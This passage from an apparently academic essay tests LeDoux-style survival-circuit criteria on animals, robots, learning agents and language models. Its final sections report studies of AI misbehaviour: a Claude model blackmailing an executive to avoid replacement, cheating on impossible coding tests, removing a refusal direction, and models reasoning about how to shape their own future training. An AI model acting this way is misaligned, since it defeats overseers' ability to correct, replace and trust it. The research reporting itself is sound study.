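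The driver keeps talking while buckling up, so there is no sign of a change in priorities. This behavior is better evidence than the driver's report of feeling calm because, as Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues point out, people's reports of fear often disagree with their bodily responses. If the buckle jammed, the driver might move to another seat, which would be a different action with the same aim. Without control precedence, though, it would not be action readiness in Frijda's emotional sense.

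Whether fastening a seat belt is learned avoidance depends on the driver's history. Someone who started doing it after hearing about crashes inferred the benefit, so the action is deliberative. But many cars chime until the driver fastens the belt, and ending the chime can reinforce fastening it, much as ending the warning signal reinforces crossing in Mowrer's theory. The driver would then have learned to avoid an annoying noise, and a judge would have to decide whether that is enough when the harm in question is a crash.

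### What each requirement costs

A definition that requires only a matched response has the advantage of covering simple animals, but it also covers almost any protective reflex, including a blink at a puff of air. "Survival circuit" would then mean little more than "protective reflex", and the definition would leave out LeDoux's idea that such a circuit organises the brain's other activities around a challenge.

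Requiring learned avoidance is a poor way to test for a survival circuit, though it is a good way to test whether an animal has learned from consequences. The requirement excludes the freezing rat, even though freezing at a tone is one of LeDoux's main examples of what the defence circuit does. It also excludes every animal that only reacts, however well its reactions protect it. But it includes the overtrained rat, whose defence circuit may be doing very little, and possibly a driver who dislikes a chime.

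Action readiness is a more plausible requirement, especially for circuits such as the feeding circuit, which can operate through a flexible search. But requiring it would leave much of the evidence on defence undecided, because an experimenter who measures freezing in a closed box hasn't given the animal a chance to do anything else. It would also exclude an animal that defended itself only with fixed patterns. LeDoux wrote in 2012 that all complex animals, including invertebrates, have survival circuits, but some of them would probably fail a test for readiness.

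The reprioritising requirement fits LeDoux's descriptions best. It separates startle from freezing without requiring a learned avoidance response, and it allows learned action to be a consequence. The hardest case for it is the rat with central amygdala damage, which might fail the requirement even though it avoids shocks very well. One answer is that this rat has a damaged survival circuit, part of which still works. Another is to treat survival circuits as Scarantino treats basic emotions, as clusters of properties that tend to occur together, none of them essential. The rat could then qualify without freezing, but borderline cases would be harder to settle.

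The larger difficulty is deciding how much reprioritising is enough. In the discussion that Mobbs moderated, the neuroscientist Kay Tye gives the example of a grazing deer that hears a twig snap. On open ground, where a predator has nowhere to hide, the deer may go on grazing. In dense brush, the same sound may make it afraid. LeDoux's texts give no threshold for cases in between, such as a deer that raises its head for a second or grazes more slowly for several minutes.

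Two conditions would make the requirement stricter. First, the changes should go beyond what the protective response makes physically unavoidable. A freezing rat can't press a lever, so its failure to press one is weak evidence. A learned threat can make a rat startle harder at a noise, which is better evidence. In the same discussion, Michael Fanselow adds that threats make rodents less sensitive to pain as well as making them freeze. Holding still doesn't explain either change.

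The second condition is that the changes should outlast the trigger. If a rat stays away from food for several minutes after a brief tone, the tone has probably changed the rat's priorities. The minimum duration is a choice, so anyone applying this condition should report which changes occurred and how long they lasted, as well as whether the animal passed.

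## Classifying built-in protective responses in robots and computers

A judge can often tell whether a machine's response is built in by reading its program or circuit diagram, without having to infer this from its behaviour. The judge still has to decide what kind of built-in response it is and which of the four requirements it meets. LeDoux reserves the term "survival circuit" for nervous systems, so a machine can at most have a mechanism that does the same job.

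### A processor and a robot arm

A computer processor that slows down as it heats is a very simple case. Sensors on the chip measure its temperature. Near a limit set by the manufacturer, often around 100 °C, the chip lowers its clock speed and voltage to produce less heat. The response can take a few milliseconds, depending on the design. If the chip stays too hot, it slows down further, and at a higher limit it switches off.

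Slowing down affects every program on the chip without giving any of them priority, so it is weak evidence that the computer's priorities have changed, as a freezing rat's failure to press a lever is for the rat's. Pausing a backup while keeping a video call running at full speed would be better evidence.

In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026), Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann covered a robot arm with ten pads, each containing a pressure sensor. In factories, arms with this skin normally stop when they hit something. The researchers made theirs pull away when the pressure in a pad rose by at least 6 hectopascals, a threshold they chose by trial on this robot. The skin sends about 25 readings a second, so up to 40 milliseconds can pass before the controller registers a touch, and the motors then need time to move the arm.

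The program converts pressure into a number between 0 and 1, which Babayeva and colleagues call the pain gain. It is 0.175 at 9 hectopascals, 0.675 at 16, and 1 at 20 or more. The researchers compared three ways of withdrawing. Once the touch has passed the threshold, the uniform reflex turns the same four joints by the same angles, whatever the gain. The location-dependent reflex imitates human withdrawal, so the gain and the place of the touch determine how far each joint turns. The Cartesian reflex moves the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second, and moves it faster if the gain is higher.

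| Response | Graded | Coordinated | Depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor slowing | Yes | Hardly | Hardly |
| Uniform reflex | No | Yes, four joints | No |
| Location-dependent reflex | Yes | Yes | Yes, on where the touch is |
| Cartesian reflex | Yes | Yes | Yes, on where the touch is and the arm's posture |

The features that help distinguish reflexes from fixed reactions in animals don't appear in their usual combinations here. The uniform reflex is coordinated but not graded, like a fixed reaction, yet it is the simplest of the three responses. Because engineers can combine these features as they choose, a more useful test is whether the machine has several protective patterns and selects among them according to the threat. The arm in this experiment had one pattern at a time, so "reflex" is a fair name for all three responses.

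The arm also fails the reprioritising requirement. When it detects a touch, it saves its position, withdraws, then returns to that position and resumes its task, much as a startled rat goes back to eating.

### Reflexes that bypass the main computer

Several laboratories have developed electronic skins that trigger a protective movement before a robot's main computer has processed the contact. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced one that responds to intense or persistent pressure "without central processing". According to TechSpot, a robot arm fitted with it recoiled when the pressure passed a preset threshold. Each sensor also sends regular pulses, and if they stop, the system marks that patch of skin as damaged or disconnected.

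Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, measured how much time a robot finger can save in this way. Their sensor has a soft surface with a camera behind it. When a pin presses into the surface, a chip next to the sensor calculates the dent's depth from the camera's image. If the depth exceeds a threshold, the chip directly commands the motors to retract the finger. In a second version, a commercial sensor sent its images to an ordinary computer, which applied the same kind of threshold and drove the same motors.

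| Average delay | Chip at the sensor (50 trials) | Ordinary computer (81 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact to command | 10.2 ms | 148.6 ms |
| Contact to movement | 28.3 ms | 169.9 ms |

Zhu and colleagues point out that 28.3 milliseconds is shorter than the delays of 65 to 137 milliseconds they cite for the human withdrawal reflex. The motors account for about 18 of the 28.3 milliseconds. They claim that their method is accurate, saves energy and is fast enough for rapid responses to contact. They call the finger's retraction an analogue of the human reflex, but do not claim that the finger feels pain.

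The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of bypassing the computer, because the two versions used different sensors. In a separate test, a desktop processor almost always calculated the depths in under a millisecond, so most of the slower version's delay probably came from its camera, the data transfer and other software.

The two versions also show why latency is a poor guide to the kind of response in a machine. One is six times faster, but both follow the same rule of retracting if the dent is too deep. A simple reflex in a machine can be slow because it has a long cable. In a rat, a delay of 10 milliseconds leaves little time to process the stimulus, but a machine can do elaborate processing in less. Zhu and colleagues' chip solves an equation for a grid of 16,384 points, and its first result is ready 0.211 milliseconds after the picture starts to arrive.

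A robot hand from China's Southern University of Science and Technology has a more discriminating response. Its skin measures how strong the pressure is, how small an area it falls on and how quickly it changes (Łysoń, 2026, *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć*). The hand loosened its fingers when it grasped a prickly chestnut, and drew back from a needle before the point went through the skin. It has at least a small repertoire, since it responded to the two kinds of contact with different movements.

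The researchers also switched the protection off, the engineering equivalent of silencing part of a brain. The hand kept moving towards the needle and lost some of its sensors. This is good evidence that the mechanism protects the hand itself, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would be reliable in daily use. Łysoń warns that overly sensitive skin could keep interrupting a robot's work with rough objects.

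### Tortoises, vehicles and layers

Robots had protective responses long before they had electronic skin. In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol, which he called tortoises. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* describes how they worked. A light sensor turned with the steering, and two vacuum tubes, which stood in for brain cells, controlled a driving motor and a steering motor. The shell hung loosely on a switch, which closed when the tortoise bumped into something. The tortoise then alternated between turning hard while driving slowly and turning slowly while driving hard, until it got free.

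While the switch was closed, the tortoise stopped responding to light because the same two tubes handled both light and collisions and couldn't do both at once. As with the slowing processor, the interruption came from the way the response worked rather than from a change of priorities.

In his 1984 book *Vehicles*, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary machines, one of which has a light sensor on each side that drives the wheel on the same side. The sensor nearer a lamp receives more light, so the wheel on that side turns faster and the vehicle swerves away. If the wires cross, the vehicle swerves towards the lamp and speeds up. Braitenberg said that the first vehicle is afraid of the lamp and the second is aggressive. Part of his point was how readily people see emotion in the behaviour of a machine with only two wires. The first vehicle's response is graded and depends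 on the lamp's direction, but nothing else competes with it, so the vehicle has no priorities to change.

Layered control gave robots competing activities. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot whose bottom layer only kept it from touching things. Further layers made it wander and then explore. The robot measured distances with sonar, and its program treated each nearby point as a repelling force that fell with the square of the distance. When the robot was wandering, the program added its intended heading as another force and used the sum as the direction of travel, so the robot veered around obstacles without stopping.

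Higher layers in Brooks's robot could suppress signals in lower ones, but the lower layers kept running, so the robot could still avoid obstacles if a higher layer was too slow to produce a result. This made the protection robust, but the priorities were the reverse of what a survival circuit needs. Exploring could override avoidance, and an obstacle changed the robot's path without making exploration less important. Brooks did recognize that some robots would need more than this. He gives the example of a robot inspecting a railway line, for which getting off the track should become far more important when it hears a train. A mechanism that detected the train and suppressed the inspection would come much closer to what LeDoux describes.

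### A warehouse robot in four steps

Suppose a robot carries boxes around a warehouse where people drive forklift trucks. A hard knock could break it. Its designers add to its protection in four steps, and at each step a judge checks the requirements again.

A delivery robot has a bumper that measures how hard something presses against it. If the force exceeds 10 newtons, the robot backs away by half a metre and then continues its delivery. This meets the matched response requirement because the robot detects a particular kind of danger and responds suitably. It doesn't meet the reprioritising requirement, because the delivery pauses only while the robot can't drive forwards and resumes straight afterwards.

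**Suppression of other tasks.** Now a knock also makes the robot stop counting stock, stop accepting new jobs and point its cameras at whatever hit it. The robot could have kept counting stock and accepting jobs while it backed away, so the knock has changed its priorities as well as its movements. This meets the basic form of the reprioritising requirement. It would not satisfy someone who wants the change to outlast the trigger, because everything returns to normal as soon as the robot has finished backing away.

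Babayeva and colleagues cite a similar control system that engineers have already built. After a collision, it selects a reaction that continues, relaxes or abandons the robot's task.

**Lasting sensitisation.** For ten minutes after a knock, the robot drives more slowly, backs away from a force of only 5 newtons and accepts only urgent jobs. It now meets the stricter form of the reprioritising requirement because the knock changes which jobs it accepts. The judge can check this by offering it the same ordinary job before the knock and five minutes after it. The lower force threshold wouldn't be enough by itself, because it only makes the reflex more sensitive.

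**Choosing a way to safety.** The designers give the robot a map and a program that predicts where a forklift will go. After a knock, the robot can move into a gap between shelves, put a pillar between itself and the forklift, leave through a door, or sound a horn so that the driver stops. It chooses the option it predicts will keep the forklift away. If that fails, it tries another, and it resumes its escape after an interruption.

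This is the first step that could meet the action readiness requirement, depending on how the robot chooses. If it works through the four options in a fixed order, it is only switching between fixed reactions. To test this, the judge should block its escape in a way the designers didn't plan for, such as parking a trolley in the gap, and see whether its next move still suits the forklift's position. Frijda would also want the robot to be able to hold back, for example by waiting for a person to step out of its path while staying ready to leave.

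| Step | Requirement first met |
|---|---|
| Response alone | Matched response |
| Suppression of other tasks | Reprioritising, basic form |
| Lasting sensitisation | Reprioritising, strict form |
| Choice of ways to safety | Action readiness, if the choice follows the danger |
| None of these steps | Learned avoidance |

The robot never meets the requirement for learned avoidance because it doesn't change what it does based on the results of its actions. Sensitisation changes its later behaviour, but any hard knock has the same effect, whatever the robot was doing and whether or not backing away helped. Its predictions about forklifts come from its designers.

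A low battery would take the robot through the same steps, but the first two would be harder to tell apart because driving to a charger takes a while and stops deliveries anyway. The judge would need to look at something the robot could do on the way, such as counting stock, and allow for the possibility that the robot stops doing it only to save power.

### Labels, beneficiaries and designers

The word "pain" in a description of a machine is not evidence about how the machine works. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robot arm with a "pain perception system". Heat produces a voltage, and if the voltage exceeds a threshold, a motor carries out a preset movement, which is only a matched response. BGR's *Can Robots Feel Pain?* has a headline saying that the Hong Kong skin makes robot pain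 possible, but the article says that robots can't actually feel pain. A developer quoted in University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* calls talk of pain "simply a shorthand" for learning from a stimulus.

Describing a device's sensor, threshold and response without using labels such as "pain" can show whether it does more than respond at a threshold. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* places "the emergence of pain" at a pressure of 12.8 kilopascals. Beyond that pressure, an electronic component in the sensor also changes from having no memory of the stimulus to having a short-term one. This change is a small step towards sensitisation, whether or not the response is called pain.

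People also mistake the protection of something else for self-protection. Öz (2026), in *Scientists Built Prosthetic 'Skin' That Mimics One Crucial Feature of Pain*, describes an artificial skin intended to protect the wearer rather than the prosthesis, by helping to prevent injury where the prosthesis presses too hard on the limb. Some laptops slow their processors at temperatures well below those that would harm the chip, to keep the case from getting too hot to touch. The Chinese robot hand uses one skin for both kinds of protection. It draws back from a needle to protect itself, but when someone bends a thin wire it is holding, its fingers shift so that it doesn't drop the wire. Switching the response off and seeing what gets damaged helps to distinguish the two. An arm that stops on contact may protect both itself and the person it hits, in which case the judge should say so.

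Finally, a person classifying a component can credit it with knowledge that only its designer had. Babayeva and colleagues wanted their arm to withdraw from touch, but two of their three reflexes only fold the arm towards its base. In some postures this moved the touched pad towards the contact. The Cartesian reflex always moved the pad away, because its program uses the direction of the contact. "Withdrawal" describes what the designers intended all three reflexes to do, but only the Cartesian reflex reliably moves the pad away from the contact.

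Walter's tortoises are an older example. According to a BBC newsreel, the tortoise Elsie returned to its hutch to recharge when its batteries began to fail, and IEEE Spectrum also describes the tortoises as doing this. They had no separate battery gauge. Bright light normally made a tortoise swerve away, but Walter expected a weak battery to make the circuit less sensitive, so that the machine would keep moving towards the bright light in its hutch. Holland concludes that someone had almost certainly disabled Elsie's steering to get the straight run home in the film. A long-exposure photograph shows Elsie finding and entering the hutch, but it can't show whether a low battery was the reason. Restored and replica tortoises have not reproduced the effect. A fair test would start the same tortoise from the same place many times, with either a full or a weak battery, and compare how often it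 went home.

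## Classifying avoidance in trained agents and language models

The warehouse robot's designers wrote its rules, so a judge could read them. A reinforcement-learning agent or a language model acquires its rules in training and stores them in a very large set of numbers called weights. Reading the weights rarely reveals why the system avoids something, so the judge has to use the kinds of intervention that researchers use on rats.

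### The animal tests in a network

Training adjusts a reinforcement-learning agent's weights according to the rewards and penalties that follow its actions. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. The animal tests have rough equivalents for both.

| Test in animals | Equivalent in a network |
|---|---|
| Testing without feedback | Stop changing the weights, and clear anything the system remembers from earlier trials |
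| Outcome devaluation | Change what the outcome is worth, and inform the system without letting it experience the change |
| Contingency degradation | Let the safe outcome come whether or not the system responds |
| Blocking the usual response | Remove that action but leave others that could serve the same aim |
| Damaging or silencing part of the brain | Fix the activity of chosen units at zero or at their average |

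Freezing the weights may not stop all learning, because a language model also reads its context, which includes the conversation so far. If it stays put on one trial and reads that nothing bad happened, it can use this on the next trial. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes the remedy, a "fresh start", which is a new conversation with nothing carried over. The experimenter must also delete any notes the system has written for itself, and then add only the information about the outcome.

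Experimenters can copy a trained system exactly, which makes the yoked comparison much cleaner than in rats. In an earlier experiment, Schulz and Scheuber used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster.

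Silencing part of a network has the same pitfalls as silencing part of an animal's brain. It can damage the network in general, so the experimenter should check that unrelated abilities survive. Timing also matters. Machine-learning researchers use "ablation" for disabling part of a trained network, but also for training a new network without that part. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) describes an agent that learned over 400,000 steps to leave an enclosure by either of two exits. The paper's ablations show which parts of the learning method the agent needed to develop efficient habits. They are closer to damaging a rat's brain before training than to silencing part of it afterwards, and they don't show what a finished agent relies on.

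### A devaluation test for an agent

Suppose that when a warning light comes on, an agent can move away for a penalty of 1 or stay for a penalty of 10. After training, it moves away every time. The experimenter then freezes its weights, removes the penalty for staying and tells the agent that it is gone, without giving the agent any new experience of staying.

| Agent | Value of moving | Value of staying | Choice |
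|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, before the change | −1 | −10 | Move |
| Agent with stored values, after the change | −1 | −10 | Move |
| Agent that plans, after the change | −1 | 0 | Stay |

As with the rats, only the model-based agent can use the new information, because it works out the value of staying when it has to choose.

Feedback during the test could hide this difference, as it can in rats. If each harmless stay halved the stored penalty, the value of staying would rise from −10 to −5, −2.5, −1.25 and then −0.625. After four stays, the agent with stored values would therefore also prefer to stay.

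The change in the penalty also has to be large enough. If the experimenter reduces it from 10 to 2, an agent that plans compares −1 for moving with −2 for staying and correctly moves, so it looks like a habitual agent. The two agents behave differently only when the penalty falls below 1, the reward lost by moving.

Some agents fall between these two. *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews agents that store a prediction of where each action will lead and store the values of those places separately. If the penalty disappears, such an agent can combine its old prediction with the new value and stay. But if the experimenter leaves the penalty in place and announces that staying no longer leads to it, the stored prediction is out of date and the agent still moves. The agent therefore passes the devaluation test but fails a test of whether it can use new information about where its actions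 lead.

Another difficulty is how to inform the agent about the penalty. The experimenter can give it a dial showing the penalty's size. But if the dial took many values during training, the agent may have learned simply to move when the dial is high and stay when it is low. It would then respond correctly without predicting anything. A better test gives the agent a kind of information that it never received in training.

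The devaluation test alone also can't distinguish an agent that acts on stored values from one that acts out of repetition. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions both as sources of habit.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a fuller experiment to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour in people. One copy of an agent trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter devalues the outcome, tests both copies without feedback, checks whether each still correctly predicts the outcome of each response, and silences the path from cue to response. If strong habits are the cause, only the longer-trained copy should keep responding, it should still predict the outcomes correctly, and silencing the path should make it stop. If weak goal-directed control is the cause, both copies should keep responding, predict the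 outcomes less accurately, and continue after the path is silenced. The design closely resembles Sears and colleagues' experiment with rats, but it works only in an agent whose habit and planning components can be separated.

### Why a penalty in training is not a threat detector

A negative reward is part of the training procedure, which uses it to adjust the agent's weights. The finished agent may contain nothing that represents the penalty or the danger that triggered it.

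An agent that loses 10 points whenever it falls into a pit on the right side of a corridor may learn to avoid the pit by keeping left. If the experimenter moves the pit to the left and the agent walks into it, the agent had learned a route and was not detecting pits. If the agent avoids the pit wherever the experimenter puts it, something in the network probably responds to pits, or to a cue such as their dark colour. The experimenter can then look for activity that tracks the pit and disable that activity.

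The minus sign has no special meaning either. In the warning light example, the trainer could add 10 to the reward for each action, so that moving earned 9 and staying earned 0. The agent would learn the same preference without ever receiving a penalty, so the penalties in the original example are not enough to show that the agent contains a threat detector.

### Learned danger signals

Some researchers have deliberately built threat detectors into learning agents. An early example is *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). The Sisyphean curse is that an agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops experiencing it, gradually forgets it, and then repeats the mistake.

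The proposed remedy is a second network called the fear model. Each time the agent reaches a catastrophe, the program labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model trains on equal numbers of each and learns to estimate the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of moves. The program penalises the agent for entering states that the fear model rates as dangerous, so the agent learns to avoid the states that tend to precede a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

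Unlike a plain penalty, the fear model detects danger. But it affects the agent only through the rewards used in training, while a separate network with stored values chooses the actions. Disabling the fear model after training would therefore leave the agent's choices unchanged, and its avoidance would be no more sensitive to devaluation than that of any other agent with stored values. A detector helps control the response only if its output reaches the process that chooses the action.

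Sanchez and Sahin (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, developed a related signal, inspired by the early development of the amygdala. It is meant for environments where some states end the agent's run without giving it useful feedback. A network with added memory produces the fear signal, which discourages the agent from exploring such states. The agents came to avoid them much as animals avoid places after fear conditioning. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviours that Sanchez and Sahin compare to anxiety disorders. Their signal is also a reward, so a judge should again switch it off in a trained agent and see whether anything changes.

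Published tests on agents that learn by trial and error have mostly concerned other effects of experience. In one experiment that Schulz and Scheuber review, agents trapped among punishing outcomes stopped acting, which the researchers called learned helplessness. But the researchers compared them with agents of other designs, not with identical agents that had never been trapped, so the trap may not have been the cause. In another experiment, agents that relied too heavily on their earliest experiences later learned their task worse than identical agents with normal training. This matters for devaluation because an agent that keeps avoiding a harmless outcome during further training may have lost some of its ability to learn.

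### Instructions and human text

Avoidance is harder to classify in language models than in rats because the models' training text includes many descriptions of frightened people, along with psychology textbooks and questionnaires. A model can therefore produce a fearful response by continuing the text in a likely way.

An experiment on GPT-4 shows how hard this is to rule out. The model's score on a standard anxiety questionnaire rose after it read accounts of traumatic events and fell again after it read a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber then asked three language models from other developers to predict how a person who read the same texts would score. All three predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. GPT-4's answers are therefore what human writing would lead a reader to expect, and we can't tell from them whether the model was in an anxious state.

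If training has changed the weights, Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing a "told copy", a copy of the model from before the training that is given a description of the training or the examples used in it. If the copy behaves like the trained model, the result can't be distinguished from the effect of a description. In their audit of 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, no study of a model trained on text had ruled out this explanation with either test.

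People can also respond differently to a danger they were told about than to one they experienced. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, some participants received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that a shock would follow. All three groups showed a bodily response to the face when they could see it, but those who had only heard about the shock did not respond when the face appeared too briefly to notice.

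### Trained refusals

Developers train language models to refuse requests such as those for help with fraud. A refusal mainly protects the people the answer might harm, not the model.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into scores. Formatting data into tables scored 1,374, while helping someone to defraud elderly people scored 583. The version of the model trained only to predict text had similar preferences, but unsafe and misaligned tasks scored lower in the finished model. Imitation of human text therefore explains some of the aversion, and later training strengthened it.

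Refusals look at least partly elicited. Arditi and colleagues, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, suppressed refusals entirely by removing a single *direction*, a pattern of activity across many units. This suggests that many different harmful requests act through one shared internal signal. The result doesn't show whether the model refuses because of what would happen if it answered, since a goal-directed refusal could depend on the same signal.

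In a devaluation test, the experimenter would tell the model that the harm can no longer occur and check whether it still refuses. But users who want harmful help have good reason to make the same claim, so a model that still refuses may be treating the claim as false. The experimenter would need a separate task to check that the model treats it as true, as Sears and colleagues had to check whether their female rats still found the safety signal frightening in the avoidance box.

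### Ending abusive conversations

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models the ability to end a conversation. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company did this mainly as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI systems. The ability is thus meant to protect the models' welfare, though Anthropic remains very uncertain whether they have any. After a model ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately start another or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

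Instructions largely explain when the models use this ability. Anthropic tells them to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks them to end the chat. It also tells them not to use it when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a journalist who tried to trigger the response, but the model kept talking. One attempt is weak evidence, but it fits a rule that reserves the response for extreme cases.

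The instructions may not fully explain this behavior. In simulated exchanges before the release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, and Anthropic also reported "a pattern of apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. But developers had already trained the model to avoid harmful tasks, and people in stories and online forums often walk away from abuse.

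Anthropic specified the order of refusing, redirecting and finally leaving, so the model may be following a fixed sequence, as a warehouse robot might when trying its escape options. Using three responses that seem to serve one aim therefore doesn't establish action readiness. A fairer test would remove the option to leave and see whether the model finds another way to end the exchange. The experimenter could also tell the model that leaving will bring the same user back in a new conversation. If it left just as often, expected relief from abuse would be a less likely explanation for its leaving.

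### Trading points against stipulated pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from animal research in which an animal has to accept something unpleasant to get something it wants. They told nine language models to choose 1, 2 or 3, with each choice earning that many points, and to maximise their points. They added that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, and varied its stated intensity from 1 to 10 or from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times. When the prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

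On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was low and switched to a lower number once it passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity. The verbal scale gave some odd results. Command R+ returned to maximising points when the pain was "excruciating", and Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time for "extremely intense" pain but only 8% of the time for "excruciating" pain.

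The models avoided an outcome that existed only in the prompt. Their choices changed with its stated value, without feedback, which is how a devaluation test identifies goal-directed action. But the prompt also contained everything needed to work out what a person would do, and people would give up a point to avoid severe pain. Keeling and colleagues conclude that some language models have a detailed model of how pain and pleasure motivate choices, but they don't infer that the language models feel pain.

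*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the experiment to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure", because models might rely on the ordinary meanings of those words or merely compare levels of intensity. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) looks inside one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, for variables that represent the stated pain or pleasure and affect the choice. Finding such variables would show how the model uses the description, but the pain would still come from that description.

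*The Pain Axis* (2026) identified a direction associated with pain and added it to the activity of three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, a technique called steering. It then tested whether the steered models would make choices that required a sacrifice. The tests were modelled on experiments in which animals in pain consume more of an effective painkiller. The options had neutral pairs of labels, such as "violet" and "yellow", since models can favour an option just because its label is A or 1. The paper concludes that models represent harm directed at themselves and act on it.

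Steering has an advantage over stipulated pain because the experimenter can keep the prompt the same and change only the model's internal activity, so a difference in choices can't come from a difference in the text. But the steering direction may represent something the model learned from human writing, such as how a character in pain behaves. To check for this, an experimenter could have an unsteered copy of the model play such a character and see whether it makes the same choices.

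### Internal states resembling fear or distress

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories about characters feeling it, averaged the model's activity over those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting "emotion vectors" responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol than when the user reported taking 1,000, although the rest of the message was the same and sounded cheerful.

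This looks like threat detection, but the threat was to the user. The best evidence involving a threat to the assistant itself comes from a fictional scenario in which an AI system learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

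The "desperate" vector also became active without a threat of that kind, when the model was running low on tokens for a programming task. In another experiment, the model had to write code that passed impossible tests. Changing the steering from strongly against the vector to strongly toward it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. A signal that rises under many kinds of pressure may change the system's priorities, but it isn't a detector for one kind of challenge. Some of the cheating runs showed no sign of desperation in the text, so a judge who read only the model's words would have missed the vector's influence.

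Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the assistant's neural activity. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text at that point, including the user's or a fictional character's. The model can still recover an emotion from earlier in the conversation when it becomes relevant. This makes the strict form of the reprioritising requirement hard to apply, because a change that outlasts its trigger could come from the model rereading the trigger.

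Steering also showed that a fear-like signal can affect judgements of danger. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) tested a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Of 65 buildings, 37 were unsafe, and the model flagged 27% of those. Adding a direction for fear, taken from emotional pictures with no damaged buildings, raised this to about 76%. Subtracting it stopped the model from calling any building unsafe. A random direction and one for happiness had no significant effect.

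Adding the fear direction made the model require less evidence before it called a building unsafe, somewhat as a learned threat makes a rat startle harder. It did not make the model better at seeing damage, since Zhou's figures imply that the model also wrongly flagged about 10 of the 28 other buildings, having flagged none of them before. The few neurons that the model needed to recognise fear in pictures played no part in this effect, so the parts that identify fear and the parts that change the judgement are at least partly separate. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering with either fear or anger moves such models towards judging a scene dangerous, so the effect may not be specific to fear.

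Inheritance from human text remains a strong explanation of these states. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found emotion representations arranged similarly in a model that had not been trained as an assistant, but didn't test whether they affect behaviour. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports emotion directions that influence output even in a very small model, with 124 million weights. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that steering can't rule out this explanation, because a model may use emotion concepts simply to predict text. Better evidence would be an internal state that tracks the system's own history and the results of its actions in ways that human emotion concepts don't fully explain.

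### Reasoning about future training

Højmark and Newman (2026) work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, they describe records of ordinary tests in which the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its answers might become training material. For instance, it considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in later models, and it took this into account in deciding what to do. This behaviour is quite unlike a flinch, and the researchers had not tried to elicit it. The tests mentioned neither training nor future models.

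OpenAI reports similar reasoning in one of its internal models during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and at other times considered the effect on training and went ahead anyway. It also sometimes asked for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward.

GLM-5.3 seems to protect a set of goals that it apparently takes to be the ones its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model could protect bad goals in the same way, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change those goals.

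If this reasoning controls what the model does, the response belongs with LeDoux and Daw's deliberative actions, because the model infers a possible harm from information about training and no particular stimulus has to trigger a fixed response. There is also no sign of a built-in reaction, such as an automatic refusal whenever training comes up, or of a wider change in priorities that persists afterwards. The response could therefore be deliberate avoidance without anything resembling a defensive survival circuit.

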